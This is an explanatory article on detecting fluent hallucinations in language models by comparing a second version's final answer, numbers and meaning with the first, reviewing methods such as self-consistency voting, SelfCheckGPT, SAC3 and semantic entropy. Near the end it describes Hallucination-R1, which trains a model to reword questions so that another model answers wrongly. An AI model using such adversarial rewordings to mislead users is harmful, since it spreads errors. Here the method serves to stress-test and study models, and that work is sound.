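# Detecting fluent but wrong answers by comparing final answers, numbers and meaning across rewordings

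## What is a fluent hallucination, and how can a second version expose it?

A language model is a program that produces text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations and choosing among them. The output usually reads well whether or not it is correct. A fluent hallucination is an output that is well formed and plausible but gets something wrong, such as a fact, a number or a calculation. One way to catch such errors without an answer key is to get a second text from the same model and compare the two.

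*Reasoning on the Manifold* (Ruan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a school problem to explain Bidirectional Manifold Consistency (BMC), which scores an answer by masking most of it, having the model rebuild it and measuring what survives. In the problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the other 9 at $2 each, so she earns $18 a day.

Suppose the model answers, "Janet has 9 eggs left and sells them at $2 each, so she earns $18 a day." On a second request it might write, "The 9 leftover eggs go for $2 apiece, which brings in $18 daily." A good check should accept this rewording because the meaning, the numbers and the result are the same, though much of the wording has changed. The model might also write, "Janet has 9 eggs left and sells them at $2 each, so she earns $20 a day." Only one figure differs from the first answer. This version is a fluent hallucination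 because it is grammatical and sounds just as confident, but its total is wrong.

### What the word covers

Researchers don't agree on what "hallucination" covers. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation research, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers then applied it to any statement that the source document did not support, even a true one. With general-purpose models, the term widened again to include fluent content that is factually wrong. The older and newer senses can conflict. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and then replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The reply contradicts the passage but is true, so a summarization researcher might call it a hallucination while a question-answering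 researcher would not.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They would not count answers that admit doubt as hallucinations. "Janet earns $20" and "I am not sure, perhaps $20" are both wrong, but only the second gives the reader a reason to check.

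When checking answers, "hallucination" should cover wrong calculations as well as false facts, because a wrong sum misleads a reader as surely as a wrong date. In ordinary use, the word often suggests only false facts, such as an invented book title. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and includes a counting error among its examples. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, but the word has one. In mathematics, according to *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models with Self-Consistency-Based Hallucination Detection* (2025), hallucinations often take the form of plausible but incorrect derivations and computations.

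Liu and colleagues object to calling every wrong answer a hallucination and reserve the word for outputs that imply something false about the situation in question. They exclude planning errors, where a model has the facts right but chooses a poor course of action. The $20 answer arguably meets even this stricter definition, since it states that 9 eggs at $2 each bring in $20. The classification matters less than the error to someone deciding whether to rely on the figure.

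### Three mistakes a check must avoid

Comparing two texts is hard because one has to define "the same." Ruan and colleagues describe three ways a single measure of sameness goes wrong.

A check can accept fluent text with a wrong result. If it counts matching words, the wrong "earns $20" scores almost as well as the correct "earns $18", because the rest of the sentence is identical and the count gives the dollar amount no extra weight. Ruan and colleagues put the word-level match for such an error above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

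A check can also accept text that is nearly identical but means the opposite. If "sells 9 eggs" becomes "buys 9 eggs", the numbers don't change and the word-level match stays at about 0.9, by the same paper's estimate, but Janet now spends $18 instead of earning it.

The opposite mistake is to reject a valid rewording. "Compute 7 × 3" and "calculate 7 × 3" mean the same thing, but a strict comparison of words flags the change of verb. A check that does this often will overwhelm its user with false alarms.

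Reducing one of these mistakes can make another more likely. A word-matching test loose enough to accept "compute" for "calculate" may also accept "sells" for "buys", and a test strict enough to catch one changed digit may reject every synonym. No single setting gets all three cases right, which is why it makes sense to use several comparisons.

### Comparing the answer, the numbers and the meaning

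The method compares a second version of the output with the first to check whether both end in the same answer, whether the numbers in the first appear again in the second, and whether the meaning is close even where the words differ. The second version may be a fresh attempt, an answer to a reworded question, a rewriting, or a copy that the model rebuilds from fragments. The comparison measures stability, meaning how much the output stays the same when the model produces it again. Correctness can only be inferred from stability, and the inference fails for a stable error, a wrong answer that the model repeats each time.

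The comparisons give the following results for the first answer above, "Janet has 9 eggs left and sells them at $2 each, so she earns $18 a day".

| Second version | Same final answer? | Numbers that reappear | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The 9 leftover eggs go for $2 apiece, which brings in $18 daily." | Yes | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| "Janet has 9 eggs left and sells them at $2 each, so she earns $20 a day." | No | 2 of 3 | No, though nearly every word matches |
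| "Janet buys 9 eggs at $2 each, which comes to $18 a day." | Yes | 3 of 3 | No |

The last row shows why comparing the final answer and the numbers is not enough. Only a comparison of meaning can catch the false statement that Janet buys eggs, and it has to be sensitive enough to detect a change in one verb.

Disagreement between answers is useful evidence of error because a question usually has many more wrong answers than right ones. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. A person has one birthday, so at least two of these dates had to be wrong, which is clear even without knowing the right one. In fact all three were wrong, because his birthday is in autumn. Two blind guesses spread evenly over the calendar would match about once in 365 tries, so a match between two dates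 would have been some evidence that the model was not guessing blindly. A match on a question with four options would be much weaker evidence.

Disagreement does not reveal which version is wrong. If the model first writes $18, which is correct, and then $20, the check flags a correct answer. Agreement can also mislead, as it did in the count of Ds. Ten trials that yield only two different values must contain at least 20 agreeing pairs out of 45, and in this case every agreeing pair shared a wrong number.

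### Tokens and two kinds of model

Models read and write in tokens. A token may be a whole word, a piece of one, a number or a punctuation mark. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the token probability of a piece of text is the one the model gave to the token that actually appears there. After "so she earns $", for instance, a model might give "18" a probability of 0.7 and "20" a probability of 0.1. For a model that writes in reading order, the probability of a whole text is the product of these values, which *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) writes as

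p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}),

where each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. A likelihood-based check trusts or distrusts an output according to such probabilities, often averaged so that long answers do not lose out merely by being long.

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce one token at a time from left to right, with each token depending on those before it (Dieleman, 2026, *Continuous diffusion language models*). A masked diffusion language model starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, using any text already on either side of each blank.

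The second design matters here because BMC requires a model that can rebuild an answer from a few surviving words, and a model that fills gaps can do this. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced LLaDA, which works this way, and Ruan and colleagues ran many of their tests on a version of it with 8 billion parameters. Diffusion models are still a minority, but development continues. Thakoor's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes one that refines blocks of 256 tokens in parallel.

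### Reading the scores

Researchers test a check by running it on answers they have already marked right or wrong. They usually summarize the results with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

If three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3, there are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half a win, which matters for a yes-or-no test, such as whether two final answers match, because ties are common.

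The AUPR (area under the precision-recall curve) summarises how precision and recall change as answers from the same ranking are accepted from the best score downwards. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of all right answers accepted so far. In the example, the order is right, right, wrong, right, wrong. Precision is 1 at the first two right answers and 3/4 at the third. The AUPR is usually calculated by averaging these three values, which gives about 0.92.

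That looks better than 0.83, but the two scales have different baselines. On a large set of answers, an uninformative score has an AUPR close to the share of answers that are right. That share also affects the AUPR of an informative score. Adding a duplicate of each wrong answer to the five above leaves the AUROC at 5/6 but lowers the AUPR to about 0.87. An AUPR therefore means little without knowing what share of the answers were right.

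Ruan and colleagues tested BMC on four sets of questions. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 problems, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They observed that a solution quickly becomes unrecoverable once it goes off course. The last column gives the share of questions LLaDA answered correctly in a single attempt.

| Benchmark | What it contains | LLaDA's share right |
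|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems that take 2 to 8 steps | 70.5% |
| MATH | High-school competition problems | 24.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | Multiple-choice science questions that depend on knowledge | 83.2% |
| GPQA | Expert-level multiple-choice science questions | 24.8% |

That column changes how some of the published figures should be interpreted. LLaDA's average token probability was a more informative test of correctness on MATH than on ARC-Challenge, even though its AUPR was lower on MATH. On ARC-Challenge, the AUPR was 0.824, but 83.2% of the answers were right, so accepting them in random order would have done about as well. The AUROC of 0.550 was also close to the 0.5 expected by chance. On MATH, the AUPR was 0.430 when only 24.4% of the answers were right, and the AUROC was 0.713.

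Some of the figures for Dream, the other main model in those experiments, are inconsistent. Ruan and colleagues report that it answered 72.0% of GSM8K correctly and that its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.641, which is better than guessing, but they give an AUPR of 0.468, far below 0.72. These figures cannot all come from the same set of answers scored in the same way. The AUROC is safer to rely on here because it does not depend on the mix of right and wrong answers.

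## Why does a high probability not show that an answer is right?

A high probability means that the words are likely in that context under the model, though people often read it as confidence that the answer is right. Probability and correctness tend to go together, but so loosely that a likelihood-based check passes many fluent hallucinations. One cause is how the check adds up token probabilities over a long text, which better arithmetic can partly correct. The other is which words the model learned to give a high probability, and no way of averaging can fix that.

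### Log-probability and perplexity

Multiplying many token probabilities together soon gives a tiny number, so researchers use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The sequence log-probability of a text with T tokens is

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}).

Dividing by T offsets the penalty on long answers and gives the length-normalized log-probability, an average per token. Undoing the logarithm turns this average into the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Perplexity is the inverse of that mean:

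perplexity = exp(−log p(x) / T).

Low perplexity means that the model gave the tokens a high average probability. A perplexity of 1 means it gave every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 10 means its average uncertainty was the same as if each token had been one of ten equally likely options.

### One digit among sixty tokens

Suppose an answer to the problem about Janet's ducks has 60 tokens. The model gives 59 of them a probability of 0.95, and the remaining token is the figure for her earnings. The model might give that token a probability of 0.90, or only 0.40 if the figure is wrong. Changing it from 0.90 to 0.40 lowers the probability of the whole text from 4.4% to 1.9%, but hardly changes the average probability per token.

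| Answer | Geometric mean | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Right figure at 0.90 | 0.949 | 1.054 |
| Wrong figure at 0.40 | 0.936 | 1.068 |
| Right figure at 0.90, one unusual word at 0.40 | 0.936 | 1.069 |
| Right figure at 0.90, two unusual words at 0.40 | 0.922 | 1.084 |

Writing "apiece" where the model predicted "each" lowers an answer's mean token probability as much as getting the sum wrong. A correct answer with two such words therefore ranks below the one with the wrong sum. Errors are even harder to detect in longer answers. In a 300-token answer, a wrong sum lowers the mean only from 0.950 to 0.947.

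Ruan and colleagues found this effect when they tested possible components of BMC on GSM8K. A cross-entropy score, which measures the probability the model assigns to the exact original words when it rebuilds an answer, had an AUROC of 0.576, the lowest of any component. They attribute this to the score's sensitivity to tokens that don't matter.

Checking the least probable token instead of the average would catch the wrong figure at 0.40, but it would also flag the synonym "apiece". Checking only the figures avoids flagging synonyms, but it requires knowing which tokens decide the answer. Even then, it misses an error if the model gave the wrong figure a high probability.

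### One answer in many wordings

A model assigns probability to a particular string of words, but a reader cares about the answer, which many different strings can express. Suppose the right answer is $18, and a model puts 60% of its probability on texts that end in $18 and 20% on texts that end in $20. If the $18 texts divide evenly among twelve wordings, each wording has 5%. If the $20 texts all use the same wording, that wording has 20%. The most probable text is then wrong, even though $18 is three times as probable as $20.

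This problem arises because probability is measured for each wording separately, and adding up the probabilities of all wordings with the same meaning corrects it. Semantic entropy takes a similar approach, grouping sampled answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. The correction helps only when the model gives the right answer the most probability across all its wordings.

### Numbers as fillers in a familiar pattern

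A model sometimes gives a wrong answer a higher probability than the right one. Ruan and colleagues describe a case in which the original text was "16 - 7 = 9. Answer: 9" and the model, after masking, rebuilt it as "16 - 7 = 10. Answer: 10" with a confidence of 0.84. They attribute the error to the model matching the template "X - Y = Z", which was very common in its training data, and treating the numbers as interchangeable.

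The high score is partly due to how Ruan and colleagues calculate confidence. At each masked position they take the probability of the most probable token, then average over positions and rebuilding steps. A high probability for "10" therefore raises the score as much as an equally high probability for "9". The equals sign and the word "Answer" are easy to predict, which raises the average further. Once one "10" is in place, the other is little more than a copy. The template explanation is an interpretation of a single example, and they did not test it separately.

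*Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) gives better evidence that training shapes a model's choice of numbers. According to Benford's law, the first digit in many collections of real-world figures is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so it is 1 about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5%. Shao and colleagues found a similar skew towards small digits in Olmo-Mix-1124, a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text.

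They then built a test in which that skew could not help, because every digit from 0 to 9 appears equally often in the correct answers. It has seven kinds of problem, such as multiplication, finding roots and continuing a sequence, with over 1,000 examples of each. They tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Mistral-7B wrote too many small digits. The digit 1 often made up more than 12% of its output, instead of the unbiased 10%, and 8 and 9 were scarce. When it got an answer wrong, the first incorrect digit leaned even more heavily towards small values.

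In one example, the error didn't involve calculation. Asked to double the last number in a list ending 2.95, 1.81, 8.26, Llama 3.1 8B identified the last number as 1.81. When the list ended in 1.05, it identified the last number correctly.

Shao and colleagues also traced how a digit's probability changes from layer to layer in the model. After points where 1, 3 and 6 were equally probable, the probability of 1 rose fastest. Digits can thus be equally probable halfway through the model and one can still end up clearly ahead, which someone who checks only the final probabilities will mistake for confidence. Switching off a small set of neurons that are strongly selective for particular digits corrected some of the wrong answers, so those neurons contribute to the errors. Proving that the skewed text created them would require a model trained on text with evenly spread digits.

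Masked diffusion models have a further weakness because they usually fill in the blanks they are most confident about first. *The Confidence Shortcut* examines how this affects the addition of long numbers. In 457 + 368, the hundreds column looks easy because 4 + 3 is 7, but the tens column carries 1, so the correct digit is 8. A model that fills in the hundreds digit before working out the carry will confidently write 7, because it hasn't yet solved the other columns that the digit depends on.

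### Why training leaves plausible errors behind

Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn from a very large body of text. The usual objective is to minimize the cross-entropy loss,

L = E[−log p̂(x)],

where x is a text from the training data, p̂(x) is the probability the model gives it, and E denotes the average over such texts. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the kind of text that people write. Truth does not appear in the formula, so if a misconception is common in the data, the model lowers its loss by learning to repeat it.

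Kalai and colleagues prove that errors would follow even if every training text were true. Their argument turns the model into a judge of statements. Imagine a pile in which half the statements are true, appearing as often as they do in the training text, and half are plausible errors picked at random. If there are |E| possible errors, the rule is to call a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise to call it an error. Let err_iiv be the share of the pile that this rule misjudges ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid"), and let err be the share of errors among the statements the model writes on its own. Then

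err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures a mismatch between the model and its training text. Specifically, δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share those statements have in the training text.

The proof starts with the errors that the rule accepts. The model gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes each one at least that often. Rejected true statements lead to errors less directly. If δ is zero, the statements below the threshold have the same total probability under the model as in the training text, where only true statements have any probability. Under the model, each true statement below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they have at most |V|/|E|. The rest of that total must be the probability of errors.

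Training keeps δ small. A model with a large δ could reduce its loss just by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down, and training tends to find such easy improvements.

Birthdays illustrate the inequality. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern connects a name to a date. Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already shown, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, that a well-calibrated model gets such facts wrong at a rate close to the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training data. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. If 20% of birthdays occur only once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of all birthdays wrong.

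The 2025 version allows for questions and for the reply "I don't know", and it spells out the corrections. With sr for the share of facts seen once and N for the number of training examples, the bound for birthdays is

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

and it holds with at least 99% probability. For sr = 20% and 100 million examples, the corrections other than δ take away about 2 percentage points and leave 18%. With one million examples they take away 12 points, so the guarantee is much weaker.

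Unlike a birthday, the answer to 9 × 2 follows a rule that a model could learn. In theory, errors on such questions come from a model too weak to represent the pattern. Kalai and colleagues use the example of an old-fashioned program that predicts each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", the program has the same input, "out of", so it cannot distinguish when "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. It must be wrong at least half the time. Counting letters is hard for a similar reason, since a model may receive DEEPSEEK as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-V3 did not count the Ds reliably, but DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, does.

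The rule in the proof is itself a likelihood-based check, and the proof applies it to errors chosen at random. Checking a model's own answers is harder. A model tends to generate text to which it assigns a high probability, so the improbable errors that the rule catches most easily are largely missing from its answers.

Kalai and colleagues think a finished product could avoid these errors. A system that looked up a fixed set of questions, used a calculator for sums and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be a poor model of ordinary text. Later training could move a model towards this behaviour, but the usual tests discourage it. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives partial credit at most. On those nine, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while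 "I don't know" earns nothing.

### Confident errors about things the model knows

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model is at least unsure when it gets wrong a question it can answer correctly. They used trivia questions from two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and kept only those that a model repeatedly answered correctly, which they took as a sign that it knew the answer. They then asked each question again after a short preamble, such as a childlike request for help with a big school project or a description of two students, Alice and Bob, taking a test.

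When the new answer was wrong, the researchers measured the model's certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Even with these cutoffs, between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were classed as certain.

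Dilution cannot explain this result, because the first two measures use only a single token at the start of the answer. Splitting of probability among wordings cannot explain it either, because semantic entropy groups wordings by meaning and still missed many of the errors. The model was therefore assigning high probability to a wrong answer.

The confident errors also recurred across the two preambles more often than expected by chance. Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of these errors found under both preambles by the number found under at least one. For Llama on TriviaQA, with confidence measured by first-token probability, the overlap was 27%, compared with less than 4% for random sets of wrong answers of the same size.

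The Alice and Bob preamble may encourage wrong answers. It says that Alice is the smarter of the two, that Bob only needs to pass, and that Bob will answer the questions. A wrong answer from Bob is a reasonable continuation of that story, so a model that gives it a high probability may be predicting the story well. Even then, the high probability would not show that the answer is right. Confident errors also occurred with the school-project preamble, which does not suggest that the answers will be wrong.

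Further training and greater size did not remove the problem. With the school-project preamble, about 20% of the basic Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of the errors from the version trained to follow instructions had a probability of 0.9 or more. Certainty was as high for Gemma-2-27B's errors as for those of the 9-billion-parameter version, and sometimes slightly higher. These models are small by current standards, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest systems.

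### Lower perplexity with fewer correct facts

Perplexity can also be a misleading way to compare models. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) studies a training method that protects personal data by limiting what the model learns from any one passage and adding random noise. A number called ε sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values give more privacy.

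The researchers trained two copies of GPT-J 6B further on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, one in the ordinary way and one with privacy protection. The articles included 231 science articles and 124 articles on AI that did not exist when GPT-J's original training data was collected. The researchers then gave each model an article's title and had it write the article. They graded the results with FactScore, an automated method that breaks a text into small claims and calculates the percentage supported by a reference source, here the real Wikipedia article.

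| Training | Science articles | AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.1% | 37.7% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 53.6% | 33.8% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 53.5% | 31.6% |

On the science topics, the model with ε = 16 often had lower perplexity than the ordinary model, but its average FactScore was lower. Someone choosing between them by perplexity would often have picked the less accurate one.

The difference in accuracy on those topics is only 2.5 percentage points, and FactScore is imperfect, since its ratings of whether the source supported a claim often differed from those of human readers. But the human readers found the same tendency in a sample of the AI articles. Where FactScore was at least 50% for both models, they gave the ordinary model an average veracity score of 0.51 and the private one 0.43. Because the experiment compares two models, it doesn't show whether, among several articles by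 the same model, the one with the lowest perplexity is the most accurate.

### Ranking answers and stating probabilities

Probability can still help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In Simhi and colleagues' experiments, right answers had higher certainty than wrong ones overall. In Ruan and colleagues' tests, LLaDA's average token probability had an AUROC of 0.753 on GSM8K but only 0.482, no better than guessing, on GPQA. How useful such a score is depends on whether one uses it to rank answers or to estimate how likely each one is to be right.

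A score is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the answers are right. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days forecast to have a 70% chance of rain. The AUROC measures ranking, which requires only that right answers score above wrong ones.

A score can be well calibrated without ranking right answers above wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. If seven of ten answers are right, a check that gives every answer 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it does not rank right answers above wrong ones. A check that gives the right answers 0.99 and the wrong ones 0.98 has a perfect AUROC of 1, but its scores imply almost 99% accuracy when the actual accuracy is 70%.

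Poor calibration is easier to fix than a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. A sample of answers already marked right or wrong can show that a score of 0.98 signals a likely error, and the cutoff can then be moved. Stretching or squeezing the scale keeps the answers in the same order, so it doesn't change the AUROC. Neither adjustment helps the check that gives every answer 0.7, because its right and wrong answers would still have the same score.

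Kalai and colleagues reproduce two OpenAI charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. Probability suits multiple-choice questions unusually well because the answer is a single letter, with only one wording and no other words to affect its probability. Good calibration on these questions is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on a paragraph of working.

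The jump from 0.5 to 0.9 in Mistral's confident errors looks like the same loss of calibration. If its right answers also became more certain, a higher cutoff would catch some of these errors. But the 10% to 40% of errors that got past the best cutoff are a ranking failure, since they scored among the right answers.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues try to get a better ranking from probability in *Efficient Self-Evaluation for Diffusion Language Models via Sequence Regeneration*. Their method, DiSE, scores a finished text by the probability the model assigns to each token given the whole text. This uses more evidence than the probabilities computed during writing, when much of the text was still blank. A wrong total of $20 may get a lower probability once the text includes both "9 eggs" and "$2 each". But if the answer states the wrong total twice, each copy can raise the other's probability.

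## Where does the second version come from?

Comparing two versions cannot expose an error that the second copies from the first. Suppose a model has written that Janet has 9 eggs left, sells them at $2 each and so earns $20 a day, and someone asks a second model to reword this answer. A faithful rewording might read, "By selling the 9 leftover eggs for $2 apiece, Janet takes in $20 daily." The final answers match, all three numbers reappear and the meaning is the same, so the wrong answer passes every comparison, and a better rewriter makes this outcome more certain.

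Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had to avoid this copying problem when they studied the reasoning that models write before answering. Models almost always state their answer in the last steps of that reasoning, so, as the researchers point out, rewording all of it would "trivially lead the model to produce the same answer".

A second version is therefore informative only if the model has to generate the result again and could get a different one. Several methods do this, but they differ in how much of the first attempt they keep, and any part they keep can carry an error into the second version.

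### Asking the same question again

The simplest way to get a second version is to ask the model the same question again without showing it the first answer. This produces a different text only if the model picks its tokens partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and higher values make it more likely to pick less probable ones.

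In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used repeated sampling to improve answers rather than to detect wrong ones. They had a model reason through a problem many times, took the answer that followed the words "The answer is" in each attempt, and chose the most frequent one. In their example, a problem about Janet's ducks, two of three sampled solutions reach the correct answer of $18, so the method selects it. The method relies on correct solutions reaching the same answer even when their reasoning differs, and on mistaken solutions reaching different answers.

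The same votes can serve as a check. If a model gives N answers, the vote share of an answer a is

share(a) = (number of the N answers equal to a) / N.

Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K correlated strongly with the share of attempts that gave the most common answer. If only 3 of 20 attempts give $20, that answer has a share of 0.15 and is suspect.

Voting over 40 attempts at each of those problems raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the length-normalized probability of its solution gave 74.1%, so the weighting didn't help. The model had assigned nearly the same probability to its right and wrong solutions.

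Variety among the attempts matters more. Beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial texts as the model writes, produces similar attempts. On a set of algebra problems, taking the most common answer from a smaller model's ten attempts gave 21.2% accuracy with beam search and 25.3% with random sampling. Forty attempts take forty times as much computation as one, but Wang and colleagues suggest that 5 or 10 give most of the improvement.

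Counting votes requires short answers that a program can match, so it doesn't work for a biography. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) extended the idea to longer texts in *SelfCheckGPT* by checking each sentence against fresh samples. They expect a model to complete "Lionel Messi is a" with "footballer" nearly every time, because its training text mentions him often. For "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally probable, so repeated samples should contradict one another.

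One method takes an answer written at temperature 0 and draws 20 more samples at temperature 1. In one version, a language model then judges whether each sample supports a given sentence of the first answer. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average, and a higher score suggests that the sentence was made up. If the judge answers yes for 15 samples and no for 5, the sentence scores 0.25.

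For test data, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages and labelled the 1,908 sentences by hand. About 73% of the sentences contained errors. Their method ranked the false sentences considerably better than GPT-3's own token probabilities, which reached an AUPR of 0.832, compared with 0.730 for random order. But the method needs a lot of computation, because checking an average passage of eight sentences takes 20 new passages and about 160 judgments.

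Asking the same question again also misses errors that a model makes consistently. In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether pi is smaller than 3.2, and it kept giving the wrong answer. Asking more times would only have made that answer look more reliable.

### Rewording the question

Some stable errors depend on how the question is worded. When Zhang and colleagues asked "Is 3691 a prime number?", the model said no, claiming that 7 and 13 divide it, and it said no again in two more samples. But when they asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, the model correctly said yes. It also concluded that 3691 is prime under two other rewordings.

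One of the repeated wrong answers gave the factors as 7 and 19 instead of 7 and 13. Comparing the numbers would have revealed the change, but a check that compared only the verdicts counted the answers as consistent.

SAC3 prompts a model to write ten questions equivalent to the original, discards any that fail an equivalence check, and has the model answer the rest from scratch. It then compares each new question-and-answer pair with the original pair. Comparing answers alone would be misleading, because "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" agrees with "yes" to "Does 3691 have other factors?" The score is the share of new pairs that disagree with the original.

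Zhang and colleagues compared this with sampling the original question ten times, using GPT-3.5. The figures are AUROCs.

| Question set | Same question again | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 0.659 | 0.994 |
| Did a senator from this state attend this college? | 0.561 | 0.997 |
| HotpotQA, general knowledge | 0.742 | 0.813 |
| NQ-open, general knowledge | 0.705 | 0.772 |

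The near-perfect scores in the first two rows are weak evidence. Every number in the first set is prime, and the researchers supplied the wrong answers themselves by writing "No". A model that answered yes to every reworded question, whatever the number, would have had a perfect AUROC. The senator questions have the same defect, since the true answer is always no. The gain of about 0.07 in the other two sets is a better guide to what rewording contributes, because there the researchers marked answers that GPT-3.5 had written.

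With ten rewordings, the method needs 31 calls, one to produce the rewordings and ten each to screen, answer and compare them. Using more than about five rewordings adds little benefit, and Zhang and colleagues recommend two to four when the number of calls needs to stay low. They also ask other models the questions, which can catch errors that only one model makes.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, combined rewording with repeated sampling. They write three rewordings of a question and sample eight answers to each, then group the 24 answers by meaning. If p(C) is the share of answers in group C, the score is the entropy

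H = −Σ p(C) log p(C),

where the sum runs over the groups. If all 24 answers agree, H is 0. If 18 have one meaning and 6 another, it is about 0.56 with natural logarithms, and it grows as the answers spread over more groups.

Rewording looks less valuable in their results than in the SAC3 figures. They ran six tests, using two models on three sets of questions. Compared with ordinary semantic entropy, adding rewordings alone raised the AUROC in three tests and lowered it in three. Most of the overall improvement came from a better way of grouping the answers. With that grouping, rewording raised the AUROC by about 0.05 in two tests, both with Qwen3-14B answering from memory, and did not raise it by more than 0.01 in the other four.

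SAC3 compares every new answer with the first one, while this entropy measures only how much the new answers differ from each other. If every rewording of the question about 3691 produced the answer "yes, it is prime", the entropy would be 0 even though the first answer was "no". A user who wants to check a particular answer therefore has to include it in the comparison.

### When the rewording changes the problem

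A reworded question can have a different correct answer. "How much could Janet make each day from her ducks' eggs?" sounds close to the original problem, but it can be read as covering all 16 eggs, which gives $32. Dropping the word "each" from "sells the rest at $2 each" leaves it unclear whether $2 is the price of one egg or of the lot. A correct answer to either version may differ from a first answer of $18, and the check will then flag the $18 even though it was right.

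Candidates therefore need screening before the model answers them. Zhang and colleagues ask a language model whether each candidate is equivalent to the original question. Tong and colleagues keep a rewording only if its semantic similarity to the original, measured by cosine, is between 0.6 and 0.95. The lower limit removes questions whose meaning differs too much, and the upper limit removes near-copies, which are unlikely to change the model's answer. A similarity score can still miss a small change that matters, such as replacing "day" with "week".

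In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built the screen into the training of a model that rewords questions. They wanted rewordings that keep the meaning of a factual question but cause a model that answered the original correctly to get it wrong. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 7,000 questions that it could answer before this training.

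Another model, DeepSeek-V3, judges whether each rewording keeps the meaning. Its instructions rule out added conditions and any change to a name, time, place, number or relationship. In the first stage of training, a rewording that fails gets no reward, and one that passes gets more the further it differs from other rewordings of the same question. The second stage adds the hunt for errors:

reward = 0 if the meaning changed or the model still answers correctly; otherwise 1 + d + h.

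Here d is the reward for variety, and h is 2 for a wrong answer and 1 for a loose match, such as an abbreviation. The answering model runs without randomness, so any change in its answer must come from the rewording of the question.

The results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, show why the screen has to work in both directions.

| Model that rewords | Rewordings that keep the meaning | Variety score |
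|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 98.7% | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.4% | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 64.7% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-3B after the first stage | 80.4% | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-3B after both stages | 87.5% | 0.93 |

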